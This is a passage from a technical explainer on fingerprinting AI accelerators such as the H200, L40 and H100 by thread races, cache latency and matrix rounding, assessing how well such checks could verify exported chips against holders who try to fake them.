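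Tee and Happel also expect that more GPUs would require more fingerprints per chip, both at registration and at each check. Their 24 chips form 276 pairs that a verifier could confuse, while 100,000 chips would form about 5 billion. Other fields of hardware identification have the same difficulty. In *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, Li and Merchant (2026) survey 37 *software PUFs*, which use software to get a physically unclonable function out of parts a device already has. They say the difficulty of testing these designs fairly on large numbers of devices is holding back their adoption.

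### Whether a holder could predict the order

PUF researchers distinguish *weak* PUFs, which have few challenges and serve mainly to generate keys, from *strong* PUFs, which have so many that a verifier can use them for authentication. Tee and Happel need a strong PUF, so there must be many possible seeds, and the answer to a new seed must be hard to predict from the answers to old ones.

The race might be predictable. In the example above, the winner depends only on each SM's delay and the time its request takes to reach the counter. The holder has the program, so they can calculate the delays from the seed. If the travel times on a given chip were fixed, the holder could measure all 132 of them, ship the chip abroad, and use an ordinary computer to calculate the order for any seed by adding each delay to the matching travel time and sorting the sums. The calculation might well take less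 than 2.9 seconds.

On a real GPU, requests that arrive together delay each other, and a small change early in a run may affect many later rounds. Those interactions would make the fingerprint harder to predict, but they could also make it less repeatable, and the verifier needs it to be repeatable. A predictor also only has to come as close to the registered fingerprint as the genuine chip does in one of its worse runs.

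The holder would have plenty of data to build a predictor from. A single H200 can run the race about 30,000 times a day with seeds the holder chooses, and the holder may have the chip for months before moving it. Tee and Happel didn't try this attack, but they published their code and data, so anyone can start on it. They expect that establishing security would take several rounds of attack and redesign, and that inside knowledge of the GPU would help a great deal. Until someone seriously attempts the attack, the experiment is evidence that the race can recognise an honest H200, but very little evidence that a determined owner couldn't fake one.

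### Functions the holder has not seen

In response, Tee and Happel propose using many fingerprinting functions and keeping some undisclosed. They argue that a holder is unlikely to break all of them, and that one who has broken every known function would still have to worry that the next challenge might use a new one.

This argument has some force because a moved chip stays away for a long time. The decoy has to answer every check during that time, and a single function it can't answer would expose it. A predictor built for one race also won't work on a program that works differently. The decoy would have to forward an unfamiliar program to the real chip, which takes extra time, or run it on a general emulator of the GPU. In Kennell and Jamieson's trial, a general emulator was slow even on a much faster processor.

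But a function stays secret only until its first use, because the verifier has to send the program to a computer that the holder controls. The holder can keep a copy and study it before the next check. The verifier can still use a disclosed function with new seeds, but the check then depends on the function's strength rather than its secrecy.

Registration is also difficult because the verifier must have the chip's results for an undisclosed function before using it in a check. The function therefore has to exist when the chip is sold. Registering ten functions with 1,800 seeds each would take nearly five days per chip, although the reserve functions could work with far fewer seeds. The verifier could also add functions later by running them on a chip that had just passed a check with an older one. This works only while the older function is unbroken, because otherwise the verifier might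 register the decoy.

The functions also need to depend on different physical properties. AtomicIncrement, LockedApart and Alpay and Alpay's memory map may all depend largely on how quickly each SM reaches shared memory. If they do, a holder who has measured those times accurately has information that would help against all of them, including unpublished versions. *G-PUF*, an earlier design that Tee and Happel cite, seems a better function to pair with the race. It overclocks a GPU until matrix multiplications produce errors, which it uses as the fingerprint. According to Li and Merchant's survey, about 56% of the response bits differed between devices (50% is ideal), and about 10% differed between runs on the same device. Customers may be less willing to accept deliberate errors in their accelerators than a three-second race.

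Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from testing the functions. Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, because designs leak and unexamined designs often have flaws. An undisclosed function might be weaker than the published one, and neither the verifier nor the public would find out until someone broke it. Keeping a few functions in reserve is a sensible way to make cheating riskier, but it can't replace evidence that at least one function resists a holder who knows how it works.

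### Work since May 2026

No independent replication of the H200 experiment appears to have been published by early December 2026, although its 480 runs add up to only about 23 minutes of computing. Alpay and Alpay's study is the closest thing to a follow-up, but it used a different fingerprint. It also tested individual identification on two different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, so it doesn't show whether the method can tell two H200s apart.

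Proposals for checking exported chips still rely on keys. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider delay-based checks feasible within about a year because such checks can use the identity functions that chips already have. They also describe a smuggling case in which, according to a 2026 indictment, three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro arranged for inspectors to see dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment already shipped to China. The dummies didn't work, so any test that required a chip to compute an answer would have exposed them, whether it used a key or a fingerprint.

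Rajaraman and colleagues class Tee and Happel's method with those that identify a chip rather than locate it, and regard it as a complement to their own location check. *CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on recognising processors, describes hardware fingerprints as inherently less secure than a dedicated key-storage component, but cheaper and easier to deploy widely.

That comparison is a reason to use the race alongside the key rather than in place of it, at least until someone has tested the race's security. A decoy would then need both an extracted key and a way to predict the race. The key can sign a short message in far less than 2.9 seconds, so the verifier could use the signature to measure distance and the race as a slower check on whether the key is still in its original chip. The holder could still leave a decoy with the extracted key to answer the quick request and forward the race to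 the chip abroad. The verifier would catch this only if the race's time limit were tight enough to reveal the delay from forwarding.

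## Two Nvidia L40 chips separated by cache latency

Tee and Happel's race probably depends on how long each SM's requests take to reach shared memory, but records only the order in which they arrive. Alpay and Başaran measured those times directly in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, an unreviewed paper from June 2026. The L40 is a data-centre GPU whose 142 working SMs share a 96 MB level-2 (L2) cache, a fast memory on the chip.

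The L2 cache consists of many *slices* in different parts of the chip. A request from a given SM has farther to travel to some slices than to others, so access times vary, although programmers usually treat the cache as one pool with one access time.

### One reader at a time

Alpay and Başaran's program measures each SM's reading time as follows:

1. It puts one group of threads on every SM. Each group reserves more than half of its SM's private memory, so a second group can't fit beside it.
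2. The SMs take turns, so no other SM's traffic delays the one that is reading.
3. The SM reads one 128-byte line of the cache 8,192 times. Each read returns the address for the next, so the SM can't start a read until the previous one has finished.
4. The SM divides the clock cycles that have passed by 8,192.

The program repeats this for 256 lines, which belong to different slices. It needs no administrator rights, and the researchers ran it on a rented L40.

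The reading times ranged from 222 to 339 cycles, or 89 to 136 nanoseconds. The fastest SM averaged 250 cycles over all the lines, and the slowest averaged 307. Repeated measurements typically differed by less than 0.01 cycles. A second program, which followed a random path through 2 MB of the cache, ranked the SMs in almost exactly the same order.

A simple model describes most of the pattern:

*L*(SM, slice) = μ + *a*(SM) + *b*(slice).

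Here μ is the average latency over the whole chip, *a* is how much slower or faster than average the SM is, and *b* is the same for the slice. If the average is 278 cycles, an SM that is 20 cycles slow should read from a slice that is 10 cycles fast in 288 cycles. The SM term spans 57 cycles and the slice term 40. Together they explain 87% of the variance, and adding one more number for each SM and each slice raises this to 98%.

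The map also shows that SMs *k* and *k* + 72 differ by only 0.99 cycles on average, which suggests that the chip has two nearly identical halves.

### Two cards with the same average

A second L40 had almost the same average reading time as the first, 277.8 cycles against 277.5. But the two cards' SM-by-SM maps had a correlation of only 0.63. After the researchers removed the small difference in averages, the remaining differences had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles and reached 37.7 cycles. A trained classifier told the two cards apart every time, with or without that correction.

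The base rate is 50%, and the differences are over a thousand times the measurement noise, so a perfect score is unsurprising. The result shows that these two cards differ, but not how often two L40s would look alike. Even if nine in ten pairs of L40s had matching maps, a randomly chosen pair would still have a one in ten chance of differing.

The researchers also measured an RTX 5090, whose reads took 120 to 174 nanoseconds. Some individual reads took as long as the L40's slowest, but the two models' averages for each SM did not overlap, which is enough to identify a card's model but not the individual chip.

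### One missing pair

Alpay and Başaran suggest that the two L40s differ because of manufacturing variation combined with each card's disabled SMs. Nvidia's guide *NVIDIA Ada GPU Architecture* (2023) shows how little the disabled SMs can contribute. The L40 uses a chip called the AD102, whose full design has 12 clusters of six SM pairs, or 72 pairs in all. The L40 has 71 pairs, so each card lacks exactly one. That allows at most 72 patterns, which give

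log₂ 72 ≈ 6.2 bits.

Among 100,000 L40s, about 1,400 would share each pattern.

The true figure may be lower because some of the disabled SMs are not defective, as Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*. If 40% of L40s had no defective SM and Nvidia always disabled the same pair on those chips, that one pattern would cover about 41% of L40s, and the information would fall to 4.6 bits.

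Telling 100,000 cards apart takes at least 16.6 bits, and manufacturing variation would have to supply ten or more of those bits. The L40's symmetry allows a rough estimate of that variation. If the two halves of the chip have the same design, the differences between matching SMs, which are only about 1 cycle, probably come from manufacturing. The two cards differed by far more, so most of the gap between them probably has another cause.

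SM numbering could explain it. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that once Nvidia has disabled some SMs, the rest are renumbered without gaps. The paper studied the H200 and B200, but if the L40 numbers its SMs similarly, a disabled pair near the start of the sequence on one card could shift every later number by two. SM 42 on one card would then sit where SM 40 sits on the other, and a comparison by number would match the wrong SMs.

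The two L40s also ran different versions of Nvidia's driver, the software that controls the GPU. If the driver affects the numbering, an update could change the fingerprint without any change to the chip. Running both cards on one driver would test this. Matching the SMs by their reading times instead of their numbers would be another test, and the published measurements should make it possible.

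If the maps then agreed to within a cycle or so, most of the difference between the cards would come from the missing pair (or the driver). The small remainder might still contain far more than ten bits of identifying information, because a difference of 1 cycle is over a hundred times the measurement noise and there are 142 SMs to compare. Nobody has yet isolated this remainder or shown that it differs reliably across many cards.

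### More gaps on the H200

Disabled SMs could reveal much more about an H200, which has 66 of its chip's 72 SM pairs enabled. There are about 156 million ways to choose the six disabled pairs, which gives about 27 bits of information if all are equally likely.

They are not equally likely. Fan and colleagues compared 28 H200s, whose SMs are in eight clusters of up to nine pairs. In 23 of them, two clusters were complete and the other six each lacked one pair. Even this common layout allows

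28 × 9⁶ ≈ 15 million

arrangements, because there are 28 ways to choose the two complete clusters and nine possible gaps in each of the others. But the verifier has to be able to see the gaps. Fan and colleagues' method takes less than a minute and shows which cluster each SM belongs to, but not its place within the cluster. The sizes of the clusters alone gave less than one bit of information in their sample.

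Reading times might show the position more precisely. *Uncovering Real GPU NoC Characteristics* (Jin, Rocca and colleagues, 2024) mapped three older Nvidia data-centre GPUs, the V100, A100 and H100. On the V100, a read took between 175 and 248 cycles depending on the slice. Two SMs in the same cluster had almost the same pattern of fast and slow slices (a correlation of 0.998), while two in distant clusters did not (−0.365). On the H100, the patterns also differed between groups of four or six SMs within a cluster. The researchers concluded that such correlations can show where an SM sits.

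The SMs' average reading times would be less useful on those GPUs than on the L40, where the slowest SM's average was 23% above the fastest's. Jin and colleagues found similar averages across the chip on those GPUs, because an SM far from some slices is close to others. A verifier would therefore need to measure an H100 slice by slice.

Another complication is that the largest chips have an L2 cache split into two parts. *DGNA* (Liu, Chen and Carlson, 2026) measured the extra time an SM needs to read from the far part on the A100 and H100, and Fan and colleagues did the same for the H200 and B200.

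| GPU | Near part, cycles | Far part, cycles | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 218 | 379 | Liu and colleagues |
| H100 | 295 | 470 | Liu and colleagues |
| H200 | 309 | 466 | Fan and colleagues |
| B200 | 364 | 725 | Fan and colleagues |

The L40 has no such step, and Liu and colleagues found only one part on the RTX 5090.

A steep step may help with fingerprinting, but it also makes the measurement depend on earlier reads. When an H200 SM reads from the far part, the GPU leaves a copy in the near part, so the next read of that data is fast. This may be why published figures disagree. Alpay and Alpay put the H200's gap at about 31 cycles, a fifth of the gap in the table.

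The type of read instruction can also affect the measured latency. On the A100, Liu and colleagues found that the instruction used in the L40 study often took about 350 or 500 cycles, while an ordinary read took about 200. On the H100, the two instructions gave similar results. A verifier would therefore have to run exactly the same program, and prepare the cache in the same way, at registration and at every check.

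Measurements of one card may also not hold for its whole model, and such variation would help a fingerprint tell cards of the same model apart. Liu and colleagues found 66 SMs beside each part of the H100's cache, compared with 46 and 62 on the A100, and inferred that Nvidia had corrected the imbalance. But Fan and colleagues found a difference of up to 12 SMs between the two sides of some H200s, which use the same chip design as the H100.

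### An hour at full load

To test whether heat and heavy work change the map, Alpay and Başaran kept the first L40 and the RTX 5090 fully busy for an hour and measured each once a minute. The L40 reached 63 °C. Its maps had a typical correlation of 1.000 with each other, and its SM averages drifted by at most 0.08 cycles. The busy map also had a correlation of 1.000 with one measured earlier while the card was idle. The RTX 5090's map was almost as steady, with a drift of 0.35 cycles.

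Another of their tests appears to contradict this. The researchers had trained a program, the *locator*, to identify which SM it was running on from 32 reading times. It was right 99.2% of the time on an idle L40, but only 8.5% of the time under load. When they retrained it on measurements from the busy card, its accuracy recovered to 91.4%.

Both results can be true because the map averages each SM's reading times over many lines, while the locator uses the 32 times separately. The averages hardly moved, but the separate times shifted with the load. The locator also has to distinguish SMs with very similar timings. The 142 averages span 57 cycles, so neighbours in the ranking are typically only 0.4 cycles apart. A shift of half a cycle can therefore make the locator confuse neighbours while the correlation stays close to 1.

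Recognising the card should be easier than recognising the SM, since the two L40s differed by about 12 cycles at a typical SM. The cards would probably remain distinguishable under load if the verifier compared averages, though Alpay and Başaran don't report that test. If telling thousands of cards apart requires using differences of 1 cycle or less, the verifier may have to register each card both idle and busy.

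The locator trained on the first L40 was also wrong every time on the second, but it did almost as badly on the first when that chip was under load. Its failure on the second therefore doesn't have to come from differences in the silicon, although Alpay and Başaran treat it as further evidence that each chip has its own identity.

An hour is also short compared with an accelerator's working life. The researchers don't report restarting a card, changing its driver or measuring it again months later, and restarts spoiled several of the earlier fingerprints. A restart or a new driver might place the test data at different memory addresses, and therefore in different slices. Averages over the whole cache should be less sensitive to this than the times for 32 particular lines.

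### A map that can be recorded once

The map is easy to copy because it is stable, which is also why it works for recognising a genuine card. One fingerprint is 32 reading times for each of 142 SMs, or 4,544 numbers. At 256 reads per line, the timed part takes about 0.13 seconds. The full map of 256 lines has about 36,000 numbers and takes a little over two minutes to measure. A holder could record it before shipping the card abroad and replay it at each check, as an impostor could with the Raspberry Pis' cycle counts.

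The verifier wouldn't notice from the timing, because the GPU times these reads with its own clock and a program on the holder's computer reports the results. The verifier can't time the reads remotely, because network jitter would hide a difference of a few dozen nanoseconds.

Asking for different cache lines at each check would add little protection. The holder can record all the lines in advance, and the additive model makes even this unnecessary. With two numbers for each SM and two for each slice, the improved model predicts a typical reading time to within about 3 cycles. To reject predicted times, the verifier would have to demand a closer match than that, while still allowing for the shifts that load causes on the genuine card. The map is also fixed and, unlike Tee and Happel's race, has no seed to make each answer new.

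## Recognising the accelerator model from arithmetic and speed

A verifier that can't tell one L40 from another may still be able to tell an L40 from an H100. It can use the last digits of the GPU's results, which depend on how the GPU rounds, and how fast the GPU calculates and reads memory.

### Why one sum can have two answers

Computers store most fractions as *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round each result to fit, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008 rounds to 1.01. The difference can be as large as the answer. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic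 Split-K Reduction* (2026) gives the example of 10³⁰, −10³⁰ and 1, which add up to 1 or 0 depending on the order.

When a GPU multiplies two large matrices, it adds thousands of products for each number in the result. As Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, both software and hardware determine the order of these additions. Software libraries divide the work into pieces, and how they divide it depends on the GPU, the size of the matrices and the library version. Each piece goes to the GPU's *matrix units* (Nvidia calls them tensor cores), circuits that add a fixed number of products in one step. Software can't change the order within that step.

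### How the matrix units differ

Nvidia publishes little about how its GPUs' matrix units do arithmetic. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) worked this out for eleven GPUs in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, using sums whose results each depend on a single design detail. They then wrote software models of the units, compared them with real GPUs on up to ten million random inputs, and corrected the models until the results matched.

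A single well-chosen sum can distinguish an A100 from an H100, provided the result returned is the one the hardware computed. To add several products, a matrix unit lines them up with the largest and cuts off everything beyond a fixed number of binary places. With 16-bit inputs, the A100 keeps 24 places and the H100 keeps 25. If the products are 1 and four copies of 2⁻²⁵ (about 0.00000003), the exact sum is 1 + 2⁻²³, which fits the 32-bit output. The H100 returns this sum, but the A100 cuts off all four small numbers and returns 1.

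The table shows how many products each matrix unit adds in one step and how many binary places it keeps.

| GPUs | 16-bit inputs | 8-bit floating-point inputs |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 products, 23 places | Not available |
| A100, A30, A2 | 8 products, 24 places | Not available |
| L40S, RTX 1000 Ada | 8 products, 24 places | 16 products, 13 places |
| H100, H200 | 16 products, 25 places | 32 products, 13 places |
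| B200, RTX PRO 6000 | 16 products, 25 places | 32 products, 25 places |

Matrix arithmetic identifies only a group of models, and some groups include both expensive accelerators and ordinary cards. For example, the matrix units of the B200, a leading data-centre accelerator, round like those of the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card.

The 8-bit results also depend on which instruction the program uses. On the H100, one instruction converts 8-bit inputs to 16-bit numbers first, which changes the rounding. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports two Nvidia instructions that give identical results on 16-bit inputs but not on 8-bit ones. A verifier would therefore have to specify the instruction as well as the sum.

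### The GPU behind a language model

A customer who pays for a language model running on an H100 usually can't see the hardware. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, tried to identify it from the model's outputs. Their main method uses *logits*, the scores the model gives to possible next words. They had the model generate random words, collected the 256 highest scores at each step, and split each score into its sign, exponent and fraction. A classifier then learned which patterns came from which platform.

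In the tests below, the researchers knew which language model was running and could train the classifier with that model running on every candidate platform.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | Base rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A100, A6000 and L40S, each with two number formats and three attention programs | 5.6% | 83.9% |
| L40 and A40, each with two number formats, two attention programs and two ways of dividing the model | 6.3% | 99.1% |
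| L40 and A40, ignoring the software settings | 50% | 98.5% |
| MI300X (from AMD), H100, L40 and A40, each with two number formats | 12.5% | 97.3% |

(An attention program carries out the step in which a language model relates each word to earlier ones.)

The 83.9% is an average. The classifier was right every time when the GPUs used a 16-bit format called bf16, but only 64% to 74% of the time when they used another, fp16. Zhang and colleagues don't say how often it confused GPUs and how often it confused attention programs. In the last test, the model ran on two MI300Xs, four H100s, or eight L40s or A40s. Dividing a model among a different number of GPUs can change the order of addition, so the classifier may have partly recognised the arrangement of the GPUs.

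It's also surprising that the classifier could separate the A100 from the L40S, since Khattak and Mikaitis found that the two GPUs' matrix units treat 16-bit inputs identically. The difference may come from libraries that add in a different order on each GPU, or from the circuits that approximate functions such as exponentials, which Cankaya says depend on the chip's architecture. If the libraries are responsible, a holder could probably run the A100's order of addition on an L40S.

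The method couldn't tell some pairs of GPUs apart. In tests with image-recognition models, it failed on the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, two cards of the same generation. Results also changed with the *batch size*, the number of requests the GPU processes together, so the verifier needs references for each common size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a provider could hide its hardware by flipping random bits in the logits.

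They also tested the classifier on language models it had never seen, but only on recognising number formats, not GPUs. Its accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, against a base rate of 25%, so at worst it did no better than guessing.

A more recent method, described in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), identifies the serving software, the attention program and the hardware platform from written replies alone, without logits. It uses prompts designed to bring out numerical differences at particular stages of the calculation. Making all systems calculate in the same way would remove this signal. *CertiSum* (2026) describes one way to do that for sums, by rounding only at the end so that the result is the same in any order and on any hardware.

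A verifier checking an accelerator can avoid some of these problems by sending its own program, which fixes the order of addition. But this also removes the differences from the libraries, leaving only the chip's arithmetic, which several models may share.

### Models that round alike but run at different speeds

The H100 and H200 have the same matrix arithmetic, but Nvidia rates the H200's memory at about 4.8 terabytes a second and the main server H100's at about 3.35. Reading 60 GB therefore takes at least 12.5 ms on an H200 and 18 ms on an H100. An operator could add a delay to make an H200 look like an H100, but an H100 can't read its memory fast enough to look like an H200. The L40S does 16-bit matrix calculations about as fast as an A100, but it has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 80 GB A100, so a verifier would need to test memory as well as calculation to tell them apart.

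Models also differ in which programs they run fastest. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) compared several ways of adding the same 4.2 million numbers. The fastest method on Nvidia's GPUs was not the fastest on AMD's MI250X. Two of the methods differed in speed by less than 0.2% on a V100 but by up to 7.8% on a GH200, which contains a newer Nvidia GPU. A verifier could compare the programs' relative speeds, but a holder with a faster chip could reproduce the expected pattern by delaying each program by the right amount.

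Latency also varies by model but, as with the L40's cache map, a distant verifier can't time it directly.

### A memory test that depends on rounding errors

Monfared and colleagues combine arithmetic and speed in one challenge. Their aim is to show that a large block of random data is still in the GPU's own memory and that the right type of GPU is processing it. The test works as follows:

1. The verifier has the random data loaded into the GPU's memory.
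2. The GPU runs a fixed series of matrix calculations on a fixed input. It repeats them with the input divided into different batches, so that the library adds the products in different orders.
3. The small differences between the results form a list of errors, *E*. The GPU hashes this list into a short key, *R* = hash(*E*).
4. The GPU uses *R* to generate a mask and XORs it with the data, so block *j* becomes dataⱼ ⊕ maskⱼ.
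5. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The GPU uses it in a hash that has to read the masked data in an unpredictable order, and returns the result.

A GPU that rounds differently gets a different *E*. Even one changed bit in *E* gives an unrelated key and mask, so the final answer is wrong. If the data has been moved to the host computer's memory, the answer may be right but arrives late.

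Monfared and colleagues ran their timing experiments on two Nvidia GPUs, the T4 and the H100. With 60 GB of data on the H100, answers took over 350 ms longer when the data was in the host's memory, which is good evidence that the test can show where the data is. But they report no results on how well the rounding key separates GPU models, and rely on earlier studies for the claim that it does. They call the key "not a secure binding" and describe their measurements as heuristic indicators rather than proofs. They leave the time limits and error rates to future work.

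The matrix calculations that produce the key always use the same input, so the key should be the same on every H100 with the same software. A holder could calculate it once on a genuine H100 and copy it to another type of GPU. Deriving the input from the verifier's random number would prevent this.

The amount of data is harder to get around. An L40S has 48 GB of memory and can't hold 60 GB of data. But an RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB, so a holder who had copied the H100's key could store all the data on that cheaper card.

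### Reproducing another GPU's arithmetic

A GPU rounds by fixed rules that other hardware can also follow. Khattak and Mikaitis published their software models, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the work to AMD's GPUs. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives tests for finding the order in which a matrix unit adds its products.

Cankaya reproduced the calculations of a whole language model using only CPUs. Cankaya's emulator follows each matrix unit's rules for cutting off digits and each library's order of addition. Cankaya also built a 4 GB table of the exponential circuit's outputs for every possible 32-bit input.

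The emulator's results matched those of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 bit for bit in one main part of the language model. In the more complicated attention part, none of 71 million intermediate values differed. Cankaya intends the emulator for inspectors who want to check a company's calculations without owning the same GPUs. But a holder could use the same program to answer a verifier's challenge, so a correct answer doesn't show what hardware produced it.

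A time limit makes the arithmetic test much stronger. Cankaya estimates that emulation takes at least ten times as much work as the plain calculation. Cankaya's example, a large server processor, peaks at 27 trillion operations a second. At 60% of that peak and with a tenfold overhead, it would complete about 1.6 trillion useful operations a second, while Nvidia rates the H100's main server version at nearly 1,000 trillion for 16-bit matrix calculations.

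One of Monfared and colleagues' timing puzzles multiplies two matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which takes

2 × 32,768³ ≈ 7 × 10¹³ operations.

An H100 at full speed would need about 0.07 seconds and the emulating processor about 44 seconds. To meet a one-second limit, the holder would need more than forty such processors, even if they shared the work perfectly. A chain of multiplications, each using the previous result, would widen the gap in seconds and make network delay less important.

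The verifier also needs a quick way to check the answer, and Monfared and colleagues use Freivalds' algorithm for this. To check that *C* = *AB*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. With floating-point numbers, however, the comparison has to allow for small rounding differences, the same differences that distinguish one GPU model from another.

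A verifier could instead ask for a hash that commits the holder to the whole result, then choose a few hundred entries at random. The holder would reveal those entries, and the verifier would recalculate them exactly with a software model, which takes only 32,768 multiplications per entry.

Another GPU model is the hardest substitute to rule out. An RTX PRO 6000 reproduces a B200's matrix arithmetic without emulation, so only speed or memory can distinguish the two. An A100 passed off as an H100 would have to recover the bit that its matrix units cut off. It could do this with its ordinary arithmetic circuits, but they are much slower. None of these studies measured how fast one GPU can imitate another, which a verifier would need to know before setting a time limit.

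### Identical answers from different chips

An arithmetic test can wrongly reject far fewer honest holders than DrawnApart's check of a claimed GPU name, which most honest visitors failed. Cankaya got identical results from repeated runs when the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the work among GPUs stayed the same. Changing the software can alter the results substantially. Intermediate results on an A100 changed by 1% to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

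Some programs give different results from run to run even when nothing else changes. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs of a language model on the same input produced different text. Cankaya traced the variation in some other models to atomic additions, whose order depends on which thread gets there first, as in Tee and Happel's fingerprint. A verifier checking the accelerator model should avoid atomic additions.

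Without such races, manufacturing differences don't affect the answer. Cankaya rented A100s in two board designs from two cloud companies, and the cards gave identical results. A verifier can therefore use any genuine A100 to produce its reference answers, but any A100 can also answer in place of another.

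## Using a fingerprint against a holder who wants to deceive

A verifier that must tell which A100 is responding needs a fingerprint that identifies the individual device. Researchers have tested most such fingerprints only on devices whose holders were not trying to deceive anyone. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Measurement | Who reports the number | Individual or model | Devices tested | Fresh challenge or fixed trait | Trials of imitation |
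|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP clock skew | Clock rate | Device writes timestamps, verifier times arrival | Individual | 69 identical PCs | Fixed | Only imaginary hosts on one PC, which were detectable |
| Heat-driven drift | Change in clock rate | Device writes timestamps, verifier times arrival | Individual | 19 candidate servers | Fixed, though load can bring it out | None |
| Wi-Fi beacons | Clock rate and jitter | Device writes timestamps, verifier times arrival | Individual | 41 home access points | Fixed | Rate copied, jitter not |
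| Vehicle messages | Clock rate | Verifier | Individual | Prototypes and a few cars | Fixed | Succeeded |
| Genuinity | Checksum and total time | Device returns checksum, verifier times it | Model | One PC against two emulators | Fresh | Emulators too slow |
| Short functions on PCs | Running times | Device | Individual | 265 PCs in two identical groups | Fixed | None |
| Raspberry Pi tasks | Cycle counts | Device | Individual | 25 boards | Fixed | None |
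| DrawnApart | Drawing times | Device | Both | 88 in the laboratory, 2,550 in the field | Fixed in the tests | Simulated false GPU names |
| H200 race | Order of threads | Device returns order, verifier can time the run | Individual | 24 GPUs | Fresh | None |
| L40 cache map | Reading times | Device | Individual | 2 GPUs | Fixed | None |
| Matrix arithmetic | Last digits of results | Device | Model | 11 GPUs | Either | Exact, but with no time limit |
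| GPU memory test | Hash and total time | Device returns hash, verifier times it | Model | T4 and H100 | Fresh, except the rounding key | None |

Researchers who tried to copy a particular device's clock rate succeeded, both on Wi-Fi and in cars. The H200 race is the only method in the table that both identifies individual devices and uses a fresh challenge, and nobody appears to have published an attempt to imitate it.

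A dishonest holder could use an emulator, a GPU of another model, a second chip of the same model, recorded or predicted answers, or the genuine chip at a distance. A test that stops one of these may do nothing against the others.

### Emulators and other models

A heavy calculation with a tight time limit excludes most emulators, but some calculations suit a time limit better than others. Monfared and colleagues tried several on Nvidia's T4. In one, the GPU searches for a number whose hash falls below a target. Each guess succeeds or fails at random, so the search times follow an exponential distribution. If a genuine GPU takes one second on average, about 5% of its searches last more than three seconds. A substitute three times slower would finish 28% of its searches within one second. The verifier would have to average many searches to tell the two apart.

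Chains of repeated squarings gave much more predictable times, because every chain has the same number of steps. Each step also depends on the result of the one before, so a holder can't finish a chain sooner by splitting it among several machines.

To rule out a real GPU of a different model, the verifier has to choose tasks on which no cheaper chip outperforms the registered model, and update the tasks whenever manufacturers release new chips.

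Monfared and colleagues accept that a holder may pass the work to an identical GPU, but an export check has to identify which chip did the work.

### Substitutes of the same model

Suppose that a verifier sets a maximum distance between matching fingerprints, and that no two of Tee and Happel's 24 chips come within it. That would mean no false match among 276 pairs. If the true false match rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent pairs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 276 pairs,

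3 / 276 ≈ 1.1%,

so even a perfect result would only show that the rate is probably below about 1%. The pairs aren't independent either, because each chip appears in 23 of them, and the real uncertainty is therefore larger.

A false-match rate of 1% is far too high when the holder can search for a lookalike. If each spare chip has probability *p* of passing as the registered chip, the chance that at least one of *K* spares passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

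| False match rate | 10 spare chips | 100 spare chips | 1,000 spare chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 pairs without a match. About 775 chips form that many pairs, so the experiment is large but possible.

The holder can also choose which chip to move. Someone with 10,000 registered chips has about 50 million pairs, and if 1 pair in 100,000 is a lookalike pair, about 500 of them are. The holder could ship one chip of a lookalike pair abroad and use the other to answer challenges for both. If the verifier tested all the chips with the same seeds, it can find the same pairs in its own register and challenge both chips of a pair at the same moment. This defence would miss a lookalike that the verifier doesn't know about,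 such as a smuggled chip or one that the holder has reported as scrapped.

More seeds help if chips that look alike on one seed usually differ on the next. Requiring a match on two seeds would then turn a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 into 1 in a million. But if two chips look alike because they have the same SMs disabled, they may match on every seed. Tee and Happel ran only two seeds on all 24 chips, which is too few to tell how often this happens.

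A stricter limit reduces false matches but also rejects more genuine chips. Suppose the verifier checks 100,000 chips, holders have moved ten of them, and the test wrongly rejects one genuine chip in 1,000. The test will then raise about 100 false alarms and ten real ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. The verifier would need a second, better test before accusing anyone.

### How machine learning predicts a PUF

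A holder without a lookalike can still try to answer without the chip. The holder can record a fixed trait, such as the L40's cache map, once and replay it, but has to predict the chip's response to a fresh challenge. Researchers have studied such predictions most closely on physically unclonable functions.

*Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) sets three requirements for a strong PUF. Nobody, including the manufacturer, can build a second one that behaves the same way. Nobody can record all its answers within days or weeks, even with free access. Nobody can easily predict its answer to a random new challenge from the answers they already have. A weak PUF keeps its few answers inside the device, whereas the L40's map is a single fixed answer that the device has to send out.

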